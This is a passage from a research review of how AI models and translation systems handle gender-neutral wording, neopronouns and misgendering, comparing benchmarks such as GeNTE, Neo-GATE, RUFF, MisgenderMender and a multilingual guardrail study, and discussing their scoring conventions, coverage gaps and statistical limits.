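Many critics object to both approaches because they regard the masculine as already neutral. The Académie française, the official authority on French, has long taken this position. If it is right, *los ciudadanos* is a good translation of *the citizens*, and rewording it makes the text longer for no benefit. Supporters reply that readers do not understand the masculine as neutral. In a 2012 study, Gygax and colleagues found that French speakers had trouble linking masculine job titles to women.

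Another objection is that signs inside words, such as a schwa or a dot, are hard to read aloud and could make reading harder for children, people with dyslexia and language learners. *Hen* barely slowed Swedish readers, but that result does not resolve the objection, because *hen* is one short pronoun and these signs can appear in several words of a sentence.

Official rules differ as well:

| Body | Year | Position |
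| --- | --- | --- |
| European Parliament | 2008, updated 2018 | Recommends gender-neutral wording |
| French education ministry | 2021 | Bars inclusive spellings with a raised dot from schools, but supports feminine job titles for women |
| High Council for Equality, France | 2022 | Promotes inclusive writing in public communication |
| Council for German Orthography | 2023 | Leaves the asterisk, colon and similar signs inside words out of the core spelling rules |
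| Bavaria | 2024 | Bars such signs in public offices, schools and universities |
| Italian education ministry | 2025 | Tells schools not to use the asterisk or schwa in official communications |

The restrictions target signs and new letters, such as the schwa, inside words, so a Bavarian university can still write *Studierende* and an Italian school *il corpo studentesco* ("the student body"). The restrictions are a strong practical reason to prefer rewording in official documents. They do not bind private writers, though, and a ban is not evidence that readers cannot understand a form.

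### A test without one right answer

People disagree about gender-neutral forms, so researchers have to decide what counts as correct before they can score translations. The Italian for *new professors* shows how much that decision matters.

GeNTE counts the masculine *nuovi professori* as wrong when the English gives no gender, though anyone who considers the masculine neutral would call it correct. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of rules for labelling gender in translations, likewise forbids annotators to treat the masculine as a neutral default.

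*Nuovo personale docente* ("new teaching staff") counts as a success in GeNTE, but in Neo-GATE it matches none of the expected words, so it lowers coverage and receives no credit.

*Nuovɜ professorɜ* is exactly what Neo-GATE rewards, but the guidelines in the mGeNTE prompt tell models to avoid neomorphemes.

A low score may therefore mean only that a system followed a different convention. This can happen even within one approach. In FairTranslate, one prompt suggested forms with a raised dot, such as *un·e*, but the researchers' published list of counted forms uses full stops, as in *un.e*. Unless the researchers converted the dots first, their totals omit some of the models' inclusive translations.

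Placeholders like those in Neo-GATE, or a list of alternatives like the one published with FairTranslate, solve the spelling problem. To compare rewording with new endings, researchers would also need to record which approach each translation takes and ask its intended readers whether they find it acceptable.

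## Which pronouns, languages, models and people the studies leave out

Most tests of pronoun use consist of short English sentences that researchers wrote about one or two people. Two studies came closer to ordinary use. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues, 2025) used a model to summarise meetings in 27 languages. *MISGENDERMENDER* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2024) collected social media posts and AI-written sentences about real trans and nonbinary people. The table compares these with the other main tests.

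| Test | Pronouns | Language | Text | People per text | Newest model | Who judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GICoref | *he*, *she*, *they*, several neopronouns | English | Articles, fan fiction | Several | Coreference systems up to 2021 | Program, using hand-made labels |
| WinoNB | *they* | English | Constructed sentences | One, plus a group | SpanBERT | Program |
| Translation test by Lauscher and colleagues | *he*, *she*, *they*, *xe*, *ey*, *vam*, an emoji, a number | English into five languages | Constructed sentences | One or two | Google Translate, Bing and DeepL, by 2023 | Native speakers |
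| MISGENDERED+ by Tang and colleagues | *he*, *she*, *they*, eight neopronouns | English | Constructed sentences | One | Claude 4 Sonnet | Program |
| Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index | *he*, *she*, *they*, eight neopronouns | English | Models' own continuations | Usually one | Claude 4 Sonnet | Program |
| Comparison of test types by Subramonian and colleagues | *he*, *she*, *they*, *xe* | English | Constructed sentences, continuations | One | OLMo 2 | Program and two researchers |
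| RUFF and WinoPron, as run by Gautam | *he*, *she*, *they*, *xe* | English | Constructed sentences | One or two | DeepSeek's retrained Llama and Qwen models | Program, with a hand-checked sample |
| RUFF, as run by Trinley and colleagues | *he*, *she*, *they* | English | Constructed sentences | One or two | OLMo 2 | Program |
| GRUFF by Mewes and colleagues | *er*, *sie*, *xier*, *en* | German | Constructed sentences | One or two | Llama 3.3 | Program |
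| *ProText* | *he*, *she*, *they*, none | English | Messages and notes | Usually one, plus the writer | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Language model, checked by people |
| Reddit test by Hartmann | *they* | English | Reddit comments | Varies | Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Program, using hand-made labels |
| mGeNTE | Neutral wording | English into four languages | Parliamentary debates | Varies | Phi 4 | GPT-4o |
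| MisgenderMender by Hossain and colleagues | *he*, *she*, *they* | English | Posts, comments, AI-written sentences | One main person | GPT-4, Gemma 7B | Crowdworkers |
| Meeting summaries by Sitaram and colleagues | No fixed set | 27 languages | Summaries of invented meetings | Several | GPT-4o | Three native speakers per language |

Researchers who include neopronouns nearly always write the test sentences themselves instead of using real text. GICoref is the only test in the table with both neopronouns and real text, and its newest results date from 2021. Of the six tests that Gautam chose in 2026, four include neopronouns, all in constructed sentences, and the two with natural text have none. There is therefore hardly any evidence on how a current model handles an article or a story about someone who goes by *ze*.

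### *Xe* as a stand-in for every neopronoun

In RUFF, WinoPron and the comparison by Subramonian and colleagues, *xe* is the only neopronoun. This keeps the tests small, since every extra pronoun set increases the number of items, but German results show that generalising from one neopronoun is risky. Averaged over all models and all numbers of distractors, Mewes and colleagues found an accuracy of 66.7% for the neopronoun *xier* and 23.5% for the neopronoun *en*, compared with 66.5% for *er* ("he"). A study that tested only one of these neopronouns would have given a misleading picture of the other. English tests with a distractor have used no neopronoun except *xe*, so it is unclear whether *xe* is more like *xier* or *en*.

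Trinley and colleagues dropped *xe* as well, because neopronouns are rare in training data and tokenizers usually split them. That is sensible for a study that traces single words through a model's layers, but it means the most detailed account so far of how models choose pronouns leaves out the pronouns that models handle worst.

*ProText* has no neopronouns either. None of the hundred people who wrote its texts used them, and the researchers did not want to ask writers to use unfamiliar pronouns. Eight LGBTQ+ people who often used neopronouns read the texts at the researchers' request and confirmed that a program could add neopronouns by search and replace. The researchers decided against this after informal trials, mainly because the models already made so many errors with *they*.

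That decision treats neopronouns as a harder version of *they*, which may be wrong. A model that changes *they* to *she* for Mrs. Thompson may have treated *they* as a sign that the writer did not know her gender. It could hardly treat *xe* that way. Only a test would show whether the model might therefore keep *xe* more reliably than *they* or replace it even more often.

### *It*, nouns and people with several pronouns

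*It* was one of the most common answers among young people in The Trevor Project's survey who named a pronoun outside the standard options. No test in the table includes it, and no other published test seems to. Such a test would be difficult to score, because a program would have to distinguish the *it* that refers to Riley from the one in *it was raining*. Whether *it* is appropriate also depends on the person and the context. *It* is right for Riley but would insult many other people, while Gemini called a baby *it* in one rewrite, and *ProText* lists this among the acceptable uses of neutral language.

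Nounself pronouns such as *star/starself* have hardly been studied either. Lauscher and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have tested one (*vam*), and they tested it only on commercial translation engines, so how chatbots handle these pronouns is unknown.

Nearly all the tests also give each person one pronoun set and count any other as an error, although many people have several. Some people are equally happy with any of their sets. For others, the right set depends on the setting. Dev and colleagues note that for some genderfluid people it depends on how they feel at the time. *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns* describes auxiliary pronouns, a second set for when other people have trouble with the preferred one. For example, someone whose pronoun is an emoji needs a second set to use in speech. Some writers alternate between a person's sets within a sentence.

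MisgenderMender allows for people who use more than one pronoun. Its profile of the actor Elliot Page lists both *he* and *they*, so a text may use either. This tests whether a program accepts both pronouns, but not whether it would use both. If a user asks for *xe* and *they* and a chatbot only writes *they*, none of these tests would record a problem. In some GICoref documents, a person's pronouns change partway through, but the main scores cover the whole collection and do not show how systems handled the change.

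Finally, some people want to be referred to without pronouns. Mewes and colleagues mention German speakers who prefer this, and others who use *dey*, but tested neither. *ProText* contains texts without pronouns, but nobody in them has asked to be described that way, so it does not test whether a model can follow such a request.

### Why "use *they*" does not carry over from English

Tests of a language's own new pronouns cover German, Dutch, Swedish, Danish and French. Sitaram and colleagues covered far more languages by asking the broader question of whether a short set of instructions in the prompt can stop a model from guessing people's gender. They wrote a separate set of these instructions, which they call guardrails, for each of 42 languages and dialects.

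In English the main instruction is easy, because *they* works for almost anyone whose gender is unknown. Native speakers explained why a translation of that advice would fail elsewhere:

- Finnish, Turkish, Hungarian, Estonian and Indonesian already have largely gender-neutral pronouns, so there is little to replace.
- Japanese speakers use nouns more than pronouns, and Korean speakers seldom use the words for *he* and *she* in everyday speech.
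- In Russian, a plural pronoun for one person sounds very unnatural.
- In Spanish and Croatian, nouns and adjectives show gender too, and many speakers thought that neutral forms would produce malformed sentences. One compared the change in Croatian to fitting "a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson".

The researchers started from Microsoft's style guides and asked ten native speakers of each language how far they agreed with the advice, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.2 overall, 4.7 for English, 3.7 for German in Germany and 3.4 for Hebrew. Germans disagreed most about the asterisk in words like *Kolleg\*innen* ("colleagues"), one of several contested neutral forms, so the revised instructions tell the model to prefer neutral nouns and to use the asterisk only if the user already has.

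The test of the guardrails used transcripts of 20 invented meetings in each of 27 languages, set in places such as hospitals, schools and offices. GPT-4o wrote the transcripts and native speakers corrected them. Some participants had a stated gender, including nonbinary and genderfluid, and others did not. GPT-4o then summarised each transcript with and without the guardrails, and three native speakers judged the summaries.

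| Share of summaries with the error | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gendering | 70% | 24% |
| Misgendering | 26% | 14% |

Gendering fell in 96% of the languages, but misgendering fell in only 54% and rose slightly in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian. The results for individual languages are rough because, with 20 meetings per language, a single summary changes a rate by five percentage points. The overall drop in gendering is too large and consistent to be chance. With the guardrails, the summaries' average quality rose from 1.7 to 1.8 out of 2.

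The researchers deliberately included people whose gender nobody could tell, so the 70% does not estimate how often GPT-4o guesses in real meetings. The study tested only one model. It describes participants by gender and not by pronoun set, so it provides no evidence on neopronouns. Only 2% of the people surveyed about the guardrails were nonbinary, which would be eight or nine people across all 42 languages and dialects. The guardrails therefore reflect what native speakers in general find acceptable, and nonbinary speakers of Croatian or Hebrew might want something else.

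Even this list of languages has large gaps. It leaves out Hindi, Bengali and all Bantu languages, including Swahili, although some Bantu languages have up to 18 noun classes.

### Tested models and current models

No published study seems to have tested how any model newer than Claude 4 Sonnet, released in May 2025, handles neopronouns. Tang and colleagues and the Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index both tested that model.

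Hartmann's study from November 2026 covers newer models, including Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.4, but they only had to label uses of *they* as singular or plural. Whether the same models would write *xyr* correctly in an email is an open question.

Other studies from 2026 used much older models. *ProText* was published eleven months after its researchers ran the models. Mewes and colleagues used a compressed version of Llama 3.3, from 2024, and left out reasoning models and models with extensive chat training. Some of these limits have good reasons. Researchers need a copy of a model to look inside it, as Trinley and colleagues did, and even with copies, that team could not run its full search on the largest models. Tests that compare the probabilities of fixed pronouns need access that commercial services often do not provide.

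Neither reason applies to a test in which a model only has to write an answer. Hartmann kept adding models while preparing the paper, and the newer ones pushed nearly all the human participants out of the top ten. Someone could update the neopronoun results in the same way. The newest models probably do at least as well as Claude 4 Sonnet at copying one person's stated pronouns, where there was little room to improve. Their performance with two people or in free writing is harder to guess, since the earlier scores there were much lower.

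### What people wanted from automatic correction

Before building MisgenderMender, Hossain and colleagues asked 33 gender-diverse adults in the United States what they would want from software that deals with misgendering. Most had experienced misgendering on social media, and about a quarter in AI-generated text.

More than three quarters of participants wanted software to detect misgendering automatically, wherever it occurred. Fewer wanted it to correct the text automatically. About two thirds supported this in news articles, biographies and AI-generated text, but only half did on social media. Some objected that editing other people's posts would restrict free speech, or would make a hostile writer look like an ally. A few wanted to see the original wording and judge it for themselves.

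Respondents also pointed out that a program needs a record of people's pronouns to correct them, and that a database of pronouns could out someone or help others to target them, a problem that better models would not solve. They wanted to be able to change their entry at any time and to have different pronouns in different places, such as a neopronoun among LGBTQ+ friends and *they* elsewhere. One suggestion was a tool that corrects pronouns in academic citations but not in job applications. The percentages are very rough because there were only 33 respondents, mostly reached through social media and groups such as Queer in AI, but these requirements are useful to a designer however many people share them.

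The researchers then collected 3,790 texts about 30 public figures, and crowdworkers marked which texts misgendered the person. GPT-4 was the best of the systems tested at detecting misgendering. Its prompt included the person's pronouns.

| Source | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts on X | 53.5% | 75.3% | 62.6% |
| YouTube comments | 80.5% | 90.6% | 85.3% |
| AI-written sentences | 42.7% | 80.6% | 55.9% |

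GPT-4 misclassified quotations and questions as misgendering, and sometimes failed to identify whom a pronoun referred to. A standard tool for detecting abusive language found none of the misgendering in the AI-written sentences, because they were polite.

Results for correcting misgendering looked much better. When given sentences that misgendered someone, GPT-4 fixed 97% of them and made unnecessary changes in 4.6%. A program that replaced words using a list fixed 78.7% and made unnecessary changes in 28.1%.

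A complete system would have to find the errors before correcting them, so a user would not get the 97% result. Of the 1,032 AI-written sentences, 263 contained misgendering. At the precision and recall in the table, GPT-4 would flag about 500 sentences, nearly 300 of them wrongly, and miss about 50 real cases. The researchers did not test what the editor would do to the wrongly flagged sentences. They wrote the prompts for the 1,032 sentences to be difficult, so ordinary AI-generated text might cause fewer false alarms.

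GPT-4 is now several generations old. The later evidence comes from the meeting summaries, which GPT-4o also checked for misgendering. Its agreement with native speakers was 0.14 on misgendering, not far above chance, and 0.42 on gendering. Working in 27 languages is harder than working in English, but this agreement is still too low for a developer to rely on a model of that generation to check its own pronouns. MisgenderMender has no neopronouns, although respondents had asked for software that supports them.

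### Speech, long conversations and records

Voice assistants can guess a speaker's gender from the sound of their voice, a problem that doesn't arise in written tests. *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (2026) describes a test in which a model hears a recording with no gendered pronouns and describes the speaker's voice and age. A program then records whether the description mainly uses *he*, *she*, *they* or no pronoun. Asking about age works well because models tend to answer with phrases such as *in her twenties*.

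The test does not cover someone who says aloud which pronouns to use. Many people pronounce *xe* and *ze* the same way, so speech transcription software may be unable to distinguish them.

None of the tests in the table covers long conversations. People may tell a chatbot a colleague's pronouns once and mention the colleague again an hour later, but the texts in *ProText* are short, and RUFF items have at most seven sentences. RUFF scores fall steadily as distractors accumulate, which is a reason for concern, though this result comes from older models.

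One of Hartmann's results suggests that more context does not always help. In 34 Reddit comments, the meaning of *they* depended on the surrounding thread, but GPT-5 labelled these comments more accurately when it could not open the thread than when it could. The threads contained a lot of irrelevant material.

The closest evidence on professional records comes from the study of meeting summaries and from Uppunda and colleagues' 2021 study, which used American records of violent deaths. Neither shows whether a program that drafts a medical note or a school report would keep a stated neopronoun. An error in such a document could matter more than one in a chat, because other staff may copy it for years.

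### What a perfect score would prove

A model clearly has a problem if it writes *he* for Aamari after reading that Aamari's pronouns are *xe/xem/xyr*. Writing *xe* shows that it handled that sentence correctly, but how far the result applies to the model's other writing depends on how well the test sentences represent that writing.

A large number of items can make a test's results look more certain than they are. The millions of items in the original *MISGENDERED* test, for example, all come from 50 texts. A model that fails on 6% of all the texts in which people might use it would still have about a 5% chance of passing 50 picked at random (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045), so even a perfect score on such a sample could not rule out a failure rate of nearly 6%. The test's 50 texts are also not a random sample. They are short and grammatically simple, and each states the person's pronouns just before the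 gap the model has to fill.

A test with a fixed list of answers also can't detect many possible errors. A model choosing between *he*, *she*, *they* and *xe* cannot call Aamari a girl or invent a hostile classmate, errors of a kind that some models made when they wrote freely. Subramonian and colleagues used two kinds of test, which sometimes gave different results. They cite a 2024 study by Lum and colleagues, in which results on constructed test sentences did not predict bias in longer tasks such as writing stories.

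Small error rates add up over a longer text. GPT-4o correctly filled about 97% of gaps for stated neopronouns. If it made errors independently and at the same rate in its own writing, a reference letter with 20 pronouns would have only a 54% chance of containing no errors. A developer who wants to know how often a product misgenders people therefore has to test the product itself on the kind of text it will produce. Sitaram and colleagues recommend such testing even for their own guardrails, which could increase misgendering in a different application.
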